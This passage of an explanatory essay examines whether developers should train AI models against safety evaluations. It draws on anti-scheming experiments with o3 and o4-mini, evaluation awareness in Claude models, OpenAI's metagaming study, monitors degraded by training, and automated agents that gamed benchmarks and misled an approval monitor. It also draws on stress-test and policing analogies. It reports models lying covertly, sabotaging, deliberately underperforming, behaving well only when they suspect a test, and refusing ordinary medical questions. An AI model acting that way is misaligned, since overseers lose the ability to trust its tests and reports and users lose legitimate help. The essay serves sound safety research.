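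If the developer penalises failure during training, the training process will tend to find a small change that lets an unsound model pass while leaving it unsound, so the chance that a passing model is sound stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards each failure and tries another method, an average of 9 sound and 9 unsound models out of every 100 will pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being sound. Training favours any adjustment that improves the score, including a dishonest one, whereas rejecting a model does not adjust it.

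A 50% chance is poor, and selection does worse if sound models are rarer or the detector is weaker. If 1% of candidates are sound and they are only twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a pass raises confidence to 2%. Selection is also expensive. In the 10% case, a developer needs five to six candidates on average to get one pass, and few companies could afford to discard that many of their largest models.

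Training on a test can also make more models sound. Confidence after a pass depends on both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio, so training increases that confidence whenever it raises the odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. In the worked example, training raised the odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25, but cut the ratio from 4.75 to about 1.06, a factor of 4.5, so a pass justified less confidence than before. If the same training had made 98% of the models sound, a pass would have justified about 98% confidence, even though the test would still have provided almost no evidence. The break-even point is just under 95% of models being sound.

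Such a large improvement is most plausible early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake good conduct, so the easiest way for it to pass is to behave well. If that habit survives later training, the finished model may behave well even though it has become clever enough to fool the test. But if the habit is shallow, the developer will have a capable model and will no longer be able to use the test to check it.

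The disagreement is now sharpest over whether developers should train on a model's internal workings. Researchers can fit a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside a model as it works and estimates, for example, whether it is lying. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues that all training already rewards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on a model's outputs but never on its internals. Using internals might even help developers reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

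Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes safer ways of training against probes from riskier ones. If a developer trains against a frozen probe, the model may learn to evade it, but researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards. If the developer refits the probe every hundred steps, each new version catches the latest evasion, and the model may end up with internals that no such probe can read. He also expects training to favour whatever is easiest for the model to learn, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn.

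A commenter on Nanda's post objects that training on a model's internals leaves developers nothing to check with. A developer that trains on behaviour can still look at the reasoning the model writes out, and one that trains on the reasoning can still look at the internals. If it trains on the internals too and the warning signs disappear, it cannot tell whether the problem is gone or only hidden. The commenter also expects companies to assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, and thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda replies that a model might defeat one kind of probe but not another, and that nobody yet has a lie detector he trusts, so withholding one from training would protect very little.

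Whether a developer should train on a safety test depends mostly on the particular model and test. Withholding the test is better when unsound models can easily learn to pass it, a fair share of candidates are already sound, and the developer can realistically reject those that fail. Training on it is better when good behaviour is the easiest way to pass, or when the developer can make only one model and would release it anyway. The case for training is also much stronger if the developer keeps another test out of training. The experiments in the next section give some evidence on how easily models learn to pass without improving.

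### How a test leaks into training

A developer can train against a withheld test without meaning to, and often without ever having a copy of it.

The simplest way for a model to be trained on a test is for the test items to appear in its training data. Searching the data for exact matches will find most copies but miss translations and rewritten versions. Items can also enter the data through text written by an older model that had been exposed to the test.

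Near copies are harder to define. Suppose a test checks whether a model will forge an invoice for an impatient manager, and the training data include a scenario about forging a receipt for an impatient client. The items are different, but a model could learn a rule about impatient people and forged documents that covers both. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to teaching a program to recognise forks. Photographs of the same forks from new angles barely test whether the program can recognise forks in general, and photographs of a new fork with a similar design aren't much better. The essay compares most evaluations to photographs of the similar new fork.

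A withheld test made of near copies of the training material can therefore give a misleadingly good result. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes models given extra training on either "aligned" or "misaligned" documents. The two groups scored differently on tests close to those documents, but about the same in ordinary chats and in tasks where the model acted as an agent. A developer that used only the close tests would have thought the training had worked.

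Published descriptions of a test can reveal how it works even if every item stays secret. A paper might explain that testers put a model in a fictional company, leave a password in a file and check whether the model uses it. A model trained on that paper may recognise the set-up and give the response that earns a good mark. Outside researchers need published methods to judge whether a test is any good, but developers could filter such papers out of the training data.

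Repeated scores also reveal information about the test, and the best of many scores is partly luck. If a developer makes 1,000 models that guess every answer on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will probably score about 66, but it would get only about 50 on new questions. A developer that sees exact scores and can control individual answers could learn even more. By changing one answer at a time and watching the total, it could work out all 100 correct answers in 101 attempts. Testers can limit this by giving less feedback, which a later section covers.

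A separate test can show how much of an improvement is real. Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that raised models' scores on safety benchmarks, then audited a model trained with the best method, using a different test with longer conversations. The model was still safer. This is better evidence than the benchmark scores alone, because the agents had been trying to raise those scores.

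Finally, employees can carry knowledge of a test into training. An engineer who helped write a deception test and later moves to post-training will know which situations it covers, and may design training exercises for them without copying any test items. A search of the training data for test items would then find nothing. To prevent this, the developer would have to separate the people who know the test from the people who train the model, which is difficult in a small company. Using an outside tester makes this easier, provided that its staff don't also advise the developer on training.

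### What a finite test cannot show

Even a test that has never leaked has a limit. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal proof that no finite test of behaviour can separate a sound model from one that behaves well only in the tested situations. The proof has three assumptions:

- Testers observe the model in a limited set of situations, out of all those it could meet.
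- Models can adjust their behaviour to clues about whether they are in a test.
- Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

The probability of any test transcript depends on what the tester asks and how the model answers at each step. The tester follows the same procedure with both models, and both give each answer with the same probability. Every possible transcript, and any score or verdict based on the transcripts, is therefore equally likely with either model, so the tester can do no better than guess. Asking more questions within the same set of situations doesn't help.

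The proof depends mostly on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. It does not show whether ordinary training produces such models or how common they are. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests remain useful for finding faults and doesn't claim that a model that passes is deceiving anyone.

In the worked example, the result limits confidence. Suppose 10 of the 200 unsound models behave perfectly whenever they are tested. Further tests can remove the other 190, but never those 10. Even if sound models always passed, confidence could not rise above 800 out of 810, or about 98.8%. If no unsound models behaved this way, this limit would not exist.

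A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava, and every test layout has guardrails beside the bridge. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. A second agent does so only when there are many guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When only half of the layouts had guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

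Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on about 1,500 examples to produce this kind of split behaviour. The model learned to output the label "refuse" when its instructions said it was being evaluated and "comply" when they said it was in use. On new questions with the original instructions, it chose the intended label every time.

The split was fragile, however. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It usually gave no valid label, and when it did, it chose "refuse" 959 times out of 960, so the "comply" behaviour had almost disappeared. The experiment shows that developers who want to build a model that behaves differently when tested can easily do so. It is weak evidence that such a model would arise by accident, or that its behaviour would survive small changes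 in the test.

There are better reasons to take the second assumption seriously. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behaviour evaluations. Test results can also mislead when a model does not recognise the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. A customer in a snowy region will face conditions every day that the tests hardly covered.

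Srivastava also calculates how many tests it takes to find a fault that appears only under a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 test questions, testers need 2,996 random questions for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The first figure again follows the rule of three, but the 1-in-1,000 rate describes the test questions, and the trigger may be far more common in real use.

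Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 test questions but in 10% of real conversations, and an unsafe model causes harm every time it sees the trigger. In 1,000 random tests, there is a 90% chance that the trigger never appears, in which case safe and unsafe models give the same results. Srivastava's formula implies that any method of estimating the rate of harm in real conversations from these answers will be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

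Testers who choose each question based on earlier answers can do better if the trigger follows a pattern, as snow does. In the worst case they gain nothing, because the trigger works like a password that they would have to guess. Someone who knows it can set off the bad behaviour at will.

### Evidence that could escape the limit

Each way around the proof removes one of its assumptions or gives testers something to observe besides answers to test questions.

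One option is to make tests harder for the model to distinguish from real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that a model's behaviour can differ between the two only as much as the information available to it differs. For example, suppose a particular phrase appears in 57% of tests and 43% of real conversations. A model that misbehaves whenever the phrase is missing will do so in 43% of tests and 57% of conversations. That gap of 14 percentage points is the largest this phrase allows. If tests and real use looked the same to the model, there would be no gap.

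This standard is hard to meet, since even such a weak clue produced a 14-point gap. To keep the gap below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to remove almost every difference in wording, format and tools. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) therefore describes its method of limiting such clues as a safeguard against one type of failure, not as a guarantee that the model is sound.

Another option is to collect evidence from real use, which adds situations that the tests left out. A car's owner, for example, will soon find out how it handles snow. This is a strong argument for post-release monitoring, but a customer may be harmed before anyone records the problem. Monitoring data are also finite, so they can miss situations too.

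Testers can also look inside the model, because two models that give the same answers may work them out differently. One might first check whether it is in a test, and a probe that detected this check would tell them apart. The probe does not have to be perfect if its error rates are known. Srivastava corrects for errors by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of conversations the probe flags, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. If a probe detects 90% of real cases, raises false alarms on 10% of the rest and flags 14% of conversations, the true share is (14 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 5%. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, and if that rate were really 14%, there might be no real cases.

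Such a probe needs to be kept out of training, like any other withheld test. It also has to work on models that its designers have not studied. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current methods can guarantee anything.

Researchers can also change a model's internals during a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends steering a model to suppress any belief that it is being tested. If the model behaves well in an ordinary test but badly when steered this way, the ordinary score was probably too favourable. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may be sound, or the steering may have failed.

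## What happened when models were trained against evaluations

Researchers have trained several models against tests of deception and other misconduct, then measured them on tests left out of training. The models usually improved on those tests too. It is harder to tell whether they became more honest or only got better at recognising a test, because both can produce the same score.

### Training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme

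In September 2025, OpenAI published an experiment with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for deception. They studied scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Models at the time did not scheme consistently, so the researchers measured a simpler stand-in, covert actions, in which a model deliberately lies, hides what it has done or leaves out important information to reach a goal. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes the work in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*.

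The researchers started with two finished OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and wrote a set of principles against lying and deception, at most a page long. They put these principles in the models' instructions, had the models attempt tasks, and kept the runs in which a model acted honestly and cited the principles as its reason. They then fine-tuned the models on those runs with the principles removed from the instructions, so the models had to learn them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded honest actions without grading the reasoning.

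The training tasks covered one narrow kind of dishonesty. In each, the model could finish its job only by breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and tell someone. A model could have passed all of these by refusing everything, so the researchers added nearly identical jobs that it could finish honestly.

The test set was much broader. Its 26 situations included sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misreported facts, and some came from real cases of deception by OpenAI's models. On these tests, covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* gives the same figures and adds that rare but serious failures remained. In some, the model cited a principle against lying and then lied.

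These rates are deliberately conservative because staff spent days reading the reasoning behind every flagged run and counted only unambiguous cases. Hobbhahn estimates that looser counting would roughly double every figure, which would leave the proportional reduction about the same.

Most of the improvement also remained after later training. The researchers trained one of the improved models on programming tasks, using more than 100 times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, compared with almost 9% before the anti-scheming training, so it kept about 94% of the reduction. But the model cited the principles less often, in 66% of cases instead of 82%, and sometimes wrote that finishing the task mattered more than being open.

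In another test, the researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a fictional version of GPT-5. After the anti-scheming training, o4-mini attempted sabotage much less often and was more open about it. In one case it emailed people about what it had done. The researchers still found situations in which it acted secretly.

This was a fairly easy case, because nobody told or trained the models to resist the anti-scheming training, and most test situations lasted only five to ten steps. The experiment is good evidence that training can reduce expedient lying in short tasks, but much weaker evidence about how training would affect a model that has a lasting goal and a reason to protect it.

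### Whether awareness caused the better behaviour

A model could pass the 26 tests by learning to be honest in general, or only when it suspects its honesty is being tested. To check for the second possibility, the researchers counted how often a model wrote in its chain of thought that its honesty or alignment was being tested. For o3 this rose from about 2% of runs to about 5%, and o4-mini also reached about 5%. Hobbhahn (2025) says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate rose even though the researchers had removed runs with such statements from the fine-tuning data.

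They then changed the models' reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. In runs where a model had written that it might be in a test, they deleted those statements and had the model continue until it produced reasoning without them. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted statements of awareness into runs that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

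So the models behaved better partly because they thought someone was testing them. But stated awareness of testing can't explain most of the original improvement. In o3, stated awareness rose by about 3 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if every additional run with a statement of awareness would otherwise have contained a covert action, the rise would account for only about a quarter of the fall.

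This estimate assumes that a model writes down its suspicion whenever it has one. If the training also increased unspoken suspicion, awareness could explain more than estimated. Hobbhahn suggests that deleting the visible statements may have left some of the underlying belief in place, which might be why deleting them didn't have a larger effect.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later Claude models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, showed awareness of being tested far more often. It stated that it was in a test in 54% of runs on Apollo's strictest measure and 80% on the next strictest. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo told Anthropic it could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to this awareness.

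Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* points out that discarding every run in which the model mentions a test, and judging it on the rest, works only if the model always says when it suspects one. Anthropic therefore compared the model's internals at different stages of training and found that the model's representations of test scenarios as artificial had grown stronger.

Anthropic then suppressed some of these representations while testing the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then said significantly less often that it was being tested, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This supports the idea that the model's good scores depended partly on recognising tests, including when it didn't say so. The evidence is not conclusive, because suppressing a representation of "fake or suspicious content" could also change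 how a model handles a real fraud. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.5 behaved more consistently than earlier models across different versions of the same conversation, which is a reason for more confidence in the scores.

The training may have made the model use an ability it already had. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked. Anthropic thinks the ability may have been there near the start of post-training and became more prominent later. Hobbhahn believes most of the awareness came from the alignment stage of training, where a developer teaches a model how to behave. But Opus 4.5 reached similar levels of awareness with a different training procedure, so the cause was probably not a single badly designed set of exercises.

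Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show stated awareness going both down and up:

- Opus 4.6 stated it less often than Opus 4.5. However, other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- Opus 4.8 stated it more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that results from Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke misconduct in simulated conversations, pointed the other way, and that Anthropic seemed confident Petri was wrong.
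- Sonnet 5 stated it significantly more often than earlier models, and its internals could largely separate tests from real use. Anthropic says this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

These comparisons describe finished models, so they cannot show how much of the awareness came from practising on scenarios that resemble tests.

Outsiders disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested affects the results. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that it did not distort Opus 4.6's results much, but expects later models to recognise tests better and say so less often. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated this awareness in Opus 4.8. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family and may share Opus 4.8's assumptions, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*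 (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also used a simple probe to look inside six models, and in all six the probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, it ranked the pair correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but they may not act on it.

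### Models that think about how they are graded

Models can become more aware of tests without any training on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined o3 during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The share of safety-test runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. A ban on training against safety tests would not have prevented this increase.

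OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a broader behavior, in which a model reasons about who is grading, rewarding or watching it when the task doesn't call for it. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden checks will run after it submits a program. Metagaming increased on both capability and safety tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also increased on a test where the length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

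Incentives affected whether the model's awareness of the test increased over training. In one test, it increased when OpenAI told the model that a score above a certain level would block its release, but not when OpenAI said that a score below that level would.

Thinking about the grader did not reliably make the model behave better. One test checks whether a model gives a safety board the same answers it gave in private. As training went on, the model reasoned more about oversight on this test, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began.

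OpenAI then compared the model at the end of this stage with the o3 it released, which had also gone through alignment training. The results varied widely between tests:

- On a test of whether the model falsifies records to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.
- On a programming task that cannot be completed, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.
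- On the test where a high score would block release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Misconduct, which here meant deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The model falsified fewer records after training, but OpenAI cannot yet tell whether it learned to be honest for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. An inspector who saw only the drop in misconduct would have no reason to check which of these had happened.

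OpenAI also looked for metagaming in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show that it knew it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

### Damage to monitors kept out of training

A developer who trains a model against one monitor may hope to check the result with another. AI safety researchers tested whether a second monitor still works after such training, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They gave the model difficult programming tasks that it could also pass with a simple cheat. It earned points for passing and lost points when one monitor flagged its work as suspicious. The researchers kept five other monitors out of training and measured how well these could still tell cheating from honest work.

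Four of the six monitors were AI reviewers, two weak and two strong. In each pair, one saw only the model's answer and the other also saw its reasoning. The other two were probes, which looked for signs of deception or cheating in how an unchanged copy of the model processed the text.

In one run, the researchers trained against the weak reviewer that saw the reasoning. The strong reviewer with the same access could pick the cheat out of a pair of answers 99.6% of the time before the training and 81% of the time afterwards. By then, both versions of the weak reviewer and both probes did no better than chance. The strong reviewer still judged the cheats suspicious, but it had also begun to judge honest answers suspicious.

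That run was extreme, and the overall results were mixed. Training against a probe seemed to make all the AI reviewers less accurate, perhaps by more than it did the other probe. Training against the strong reviewer, which the model rarely fooled, seemed to make most of the other monitors more accurate. But in the rare cases where cheats looked less suspicious to the strong reviewer, they looked less suspicious to the weak one by at least a similar amount.

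The researchers warn against relying on any one of these effects. They used one small model and one kind of task, ran the training a few dozen times, and often had wide margins of error. They think a developer who trains against AI reviewers and checks the result with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. But they could not have predicted which combinations would cause damage, so they recommend that developers test a withheld monitor before relying on it.

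Some of the damage can be repaired. The experiments suggest that cheats more often come to look less suspicious than before, but still more suspicious than honest work, than become impossible to tell apart from it. When they can still be told apart, a developer can restore much of the monitor's value by lowering the score at which it raises an alarm. Checking the withheld monitors several times during training would also reveal a gradual decline in how well they detect cheating. But if the developer keeps changing the training until those monitors give good results, they no longer count as withheld because their results are shaping the training.

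### Safety training that lasted

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that most safety training lasted through further training in models that act through tools. Plaut had expected it to weaken, as earlier research found it can in chatbots even when the new data are harmless.

Plaut used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that a careless agent could handle dangerously. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B chose a dose itself and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

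The experiment covered four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Plaut trained each model on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, then repeated this with two other random splits. An AI evaluator gave every run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. When GPT-5 mini scored the training runs, Qwen 3 32B scored the test runs, and vice versa, so a model that had learned only to score well with one evaluator would have gained little on the tests.

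Before this training, the four models scored only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety when Qwen 3 32B evaluated them. Plaut trained some copies on safety, some on helpfulness, and some on safety followed by helpfulness. The last group kept an average of 84% of the safety advantage that the safety-only copies had over the helpfulness-only copies. Hypothetically, if helpfulness-only copies scored 1.5 and safety-only copies scored 2.5, keeping 84% of the difference would mean a score of 2.34. The share ranged from 64% to 105% across models and settings, and the values above 100% were probably due to chance.

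This agrees with OpenAI and Apollo's finding that programming practice undid little of the anti-scheming training. Both results count against the view that safety training is always superficial and easily undone by later training. But when Plaut did the safety training after the helpfulness training, it erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness. One possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was ineffective, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out.

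Across all the training combinations, models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness, and training on both at once did not prevent this. Some stronger models, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both, so the tradeoff is not inherent in the tasks.

The reserved tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, and both evaluators followed the same scoring instructions. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that safety training can last than that it carries over to unfamiliar situations. Plaut also used only one training method, and none of the four models was close to the most advanced.

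### Automated training against ten failures

Anthropic's AI agents searched for training methods that raise safety scores on a wider range of misconduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave them ten failures to reduce. These included deception, flattery, power seeking, leaks of private information and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open-weight models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

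For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, received its scores on three to five public benchmarks and tried again. They never saw the test questions. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, and a separate AI monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data.

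For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In Petri audits, the methods reduced misconduct for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which suggests that training on several different tests matters.

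Chen and colleagues measure progress by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training closes. A model that started at 60% would rise to 70% if training closed a quarter of the gap. In two comparison runs on flattery, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap, so the training helped but left most of the problem in place.

The tests were independent of the training to different degrees:

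| Test | How the project used it | Independent of training? |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks per failure | Agents saw the scores and tried to raise them | No |
| One withheld benchmark per failure | Agents never saw it, but the researchers used it to choose among the leading methods | Yes for the top-scoring methods; only partly for the methods chosen with it |
| Petri audits in the main study | Nobody trained on the results or used them to choose a method | Yes |
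| Petri audits in later work on larger models | Agents tried to raise the scores | No |

The last row includes the project's most ambitious result. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. With the best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri was the target of this training, so the result shows that an agent can raise a Petri score with little training data, but not that the model would do nearly as well as the released one on a test the agent had not used.

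Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that resembled the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some attempts fell into more than one group). None of the methods the project reported came from cheating. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it might have missed some of the same things they missed.

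The main study is still some of the best evidence that training against safety tests can improve behaviour beyond them, because the agents had no access to two kinds of test. The evidence applies only to failures that someone already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they describe all their tests as stand-ins for behaviour in real use.

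### Training models not to distinguish tests from real use

A model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* describes how Santos-Grueiro tried to prevent this by removing the distinction between testing and use from the model's internals. During training, a probe predicts from those internals whether the model is in a test or in use, and the training penalises the model when the probe is correct. The penalty is meant to make it hard for the model to base its behaviour on the difference.

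Santos-Grueiro tried this on two open-weight models with three deliberately created faults. The faults were agreeing with false scientific claims when talking to a particular kind of person, writing insecure programs after a certain trigger, and revealing memorised private information when the context suggested special access. The training reduced all three without making the models measurably less useful for their tasks.

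How the penalty worked was less reassuring. Agreement with false claims disappeared abruptly once the penalty reached a moderate strength, and the probe could no longer detect the distinction. The insecure programs subsided while the probe could still detect it. In some runs, a stronger penalty suppressed a fault and a still stronger one brought it back. A developer could not assume that a setting that worked on one model would work on another.

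Where the probe fails, the model may still hold the same information in a form the probe cannot read. Santos-Grueiro also planted these faults, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work on faults that arise during ordinary training.

One milder option is to select on a model's awareness of tests instead of training against it. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, Chen and colleagues did this by rejecting any solution that increased awareness. This can work only as well as the measure of awareness, because a model can mention tests less often and still recognise them, as Opus 4.6 did.

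Hobbhahn worries that every remedy might make awareness harder to see without reducing it. OpenAI has a similar concern about training directly against metagaming, using either the model's written reasoning or probes. Instead, it is using models' written reasoning, while it remains readable, to check whether new detection methods work.

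## Published and secret tests in other fields

Schools, traffic police, bank supervisors and car regulators have long had to decide how much to reveal in advance about their checks. AI regulators can learn from them how secrecy affects people's efforts to comply, and what goes wrong when a product can detect that it is being tested.

### Lazear's speeding model

Police can patrol only part of a road. If they announce their positions, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep them secret, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine outweighs the time saved. The economist Edward Lazear applied this reasoning to school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He concluded that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the exam will cover, because otherwise they may learn nothing. More able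 pupils do better with a vaguer standard, which gives them a reason to study everything.

A simplified version of the model can be applied to AI. Suppose a developer has 100 bad behaviours to fix, a regulator can test 20 of them, and each failure the regulator finds costs the developer 10. If the regulator picks the 20 at random and keeps them secret, each behaviour has a 20% chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs the developer 2 on average. The developer therefore fixes all 100 if each fix costs 1, but none if each fix costs 3.

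If the regulator announces the 20 behaviours, the developer is sure to pay a penalty of 10 for each one it leaves unfixed and nothing for the other 80. It therefore fixes only the 20, whether a fix costs 1 or 3. In general, with *n* behaviours, *m* tests and a penalty of *K*, a developer facing secret tests saves money by fixing every behaviour that costs less than *K* × *m*/*n* to fix. If the tests are announced, it is worth spending up to *K* on each fix, but only for the *m* behaviours on the list.

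The regulator can also reveal part of its plan. Suppose it publishes a list of 60 behaviours and says it will test 20 of them, without saying which. Each listed behaviour then has a one in three chance of being tested, and the expected penalty rises to 3.33. The table shows how many behaviours the developer fixes under each policy.

| Cost of one fix | Secret choice from all 100 | Secret choice from a published list of 60 | All 20 announced |
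|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a fix costs 3, the regulator could also make full secrecy work by raising the penalty above 15 or testing more than 30 behaviours.

These figures are numbers of fixes, but a regulator also wants to know how many faults remain. If it announces the 20 behaviours, the developer gets a perfect score while the other 80 faults remain. The secret test is accurate whether a fix costs 1 or 3, because the developer has either fixed every fault and passes the whole test, or fixed none and fails all of it.

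The lesson carries over to AI. If a safety problem is expensive to fix and the regulator can test for it only occasionally, a secret test may not persuade the developer to fix it. But a driver who slows down for a patrol is in fact driving slowly on that stretch of road, whereas a developer that knows which behaviours are in the test may train the model on a few examples of each, and the model may then behave well only in similar cases. The true number of fixes would then be below 20.

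Training can also fix problems it didn't target. In OpenAI and Apollo's experiment, training against one narrow kind of dishonesty reduced many other kinds. The simplified model, however, assumes that each fix requires separate effort from the developer.

Another difference is that a regulator can run thousands of copies of a model at once. With cheap automated tests, the regulator might cover all 100 behaviours, and the developer would then fix everything that costs less than 10 to fix, even if it knew the whole plan. Whether the regulator keeps the plan secret would still affect the developer's effort on tests that need expert attackers and weeks of work. Developers can run copies too, so they can practise on a published test as often as they like.

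### Bank stress tests

Every year the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, estimates how large banks would cope with a severe recession. It writes a scenario, such as one with rising unemployment and falling house prices, and uses its own models to project each bank's losses and income. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must have, meaning funds from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. A bank that does badly needs more capital, which leaves it less to pay out to shareholders.

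The Fed published its stress-test scenarios but kept much of the models secret. Until 2018 it described the models only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Under rules it introduced in 2019, it released more information about certain equations and key variables and showed how the models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks could then see roughly how the models worked, but could not calculate their own results exactly.

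Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, set out the trade-off mathematically. Banks that know the regulator's model will game it, for instance by buying assets whose risks it underestimates. Keeping the model secret prevents this, but fear of failing the test may then lead banks to avoid investments that would benefit society.

Suppose a bank could earn 2 by lending to small businesses, but sees a 30% chance that the secret model will penalize those loans, which would cost the bank 10. The expected cost is 3, so the bank doesn't lend. If the Fed makes the test easier and the chance falls to 15%, the expected cost is 1.5 and the bank lends. But banks that are too weak may also pass an easier test. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be best even when the regulator can adjust the difficulty, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if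 a shortage of capital does little damage.

AI developers could become too cautious in the same way. If they don't know which biology questions count as dangerous in a secret test, they may train a model to refuse ordinary medical questions as well. A regulator that uses secret safeguard tests should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Banks also objected that a formula they could not see determined a legal requirement. The American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute and other trade groups sued the Fed in Ohio. They argued that its secrecy violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, shared some of their concerns. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal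 to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that she criticized the limited transparency, the volatile results and the lack of a way to appeal.

Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether the test works. In *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, Kupiec argues that outsiders cannot check the accuracy of confidential models, and uses data from the 2008 financial crisis to show that inaccurate ones could misdirect banks' resources at great cost. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes Fed governor Stephen Miran as saying that the stress test had "not yet faced the rigorous testing" that disclosure would bring.

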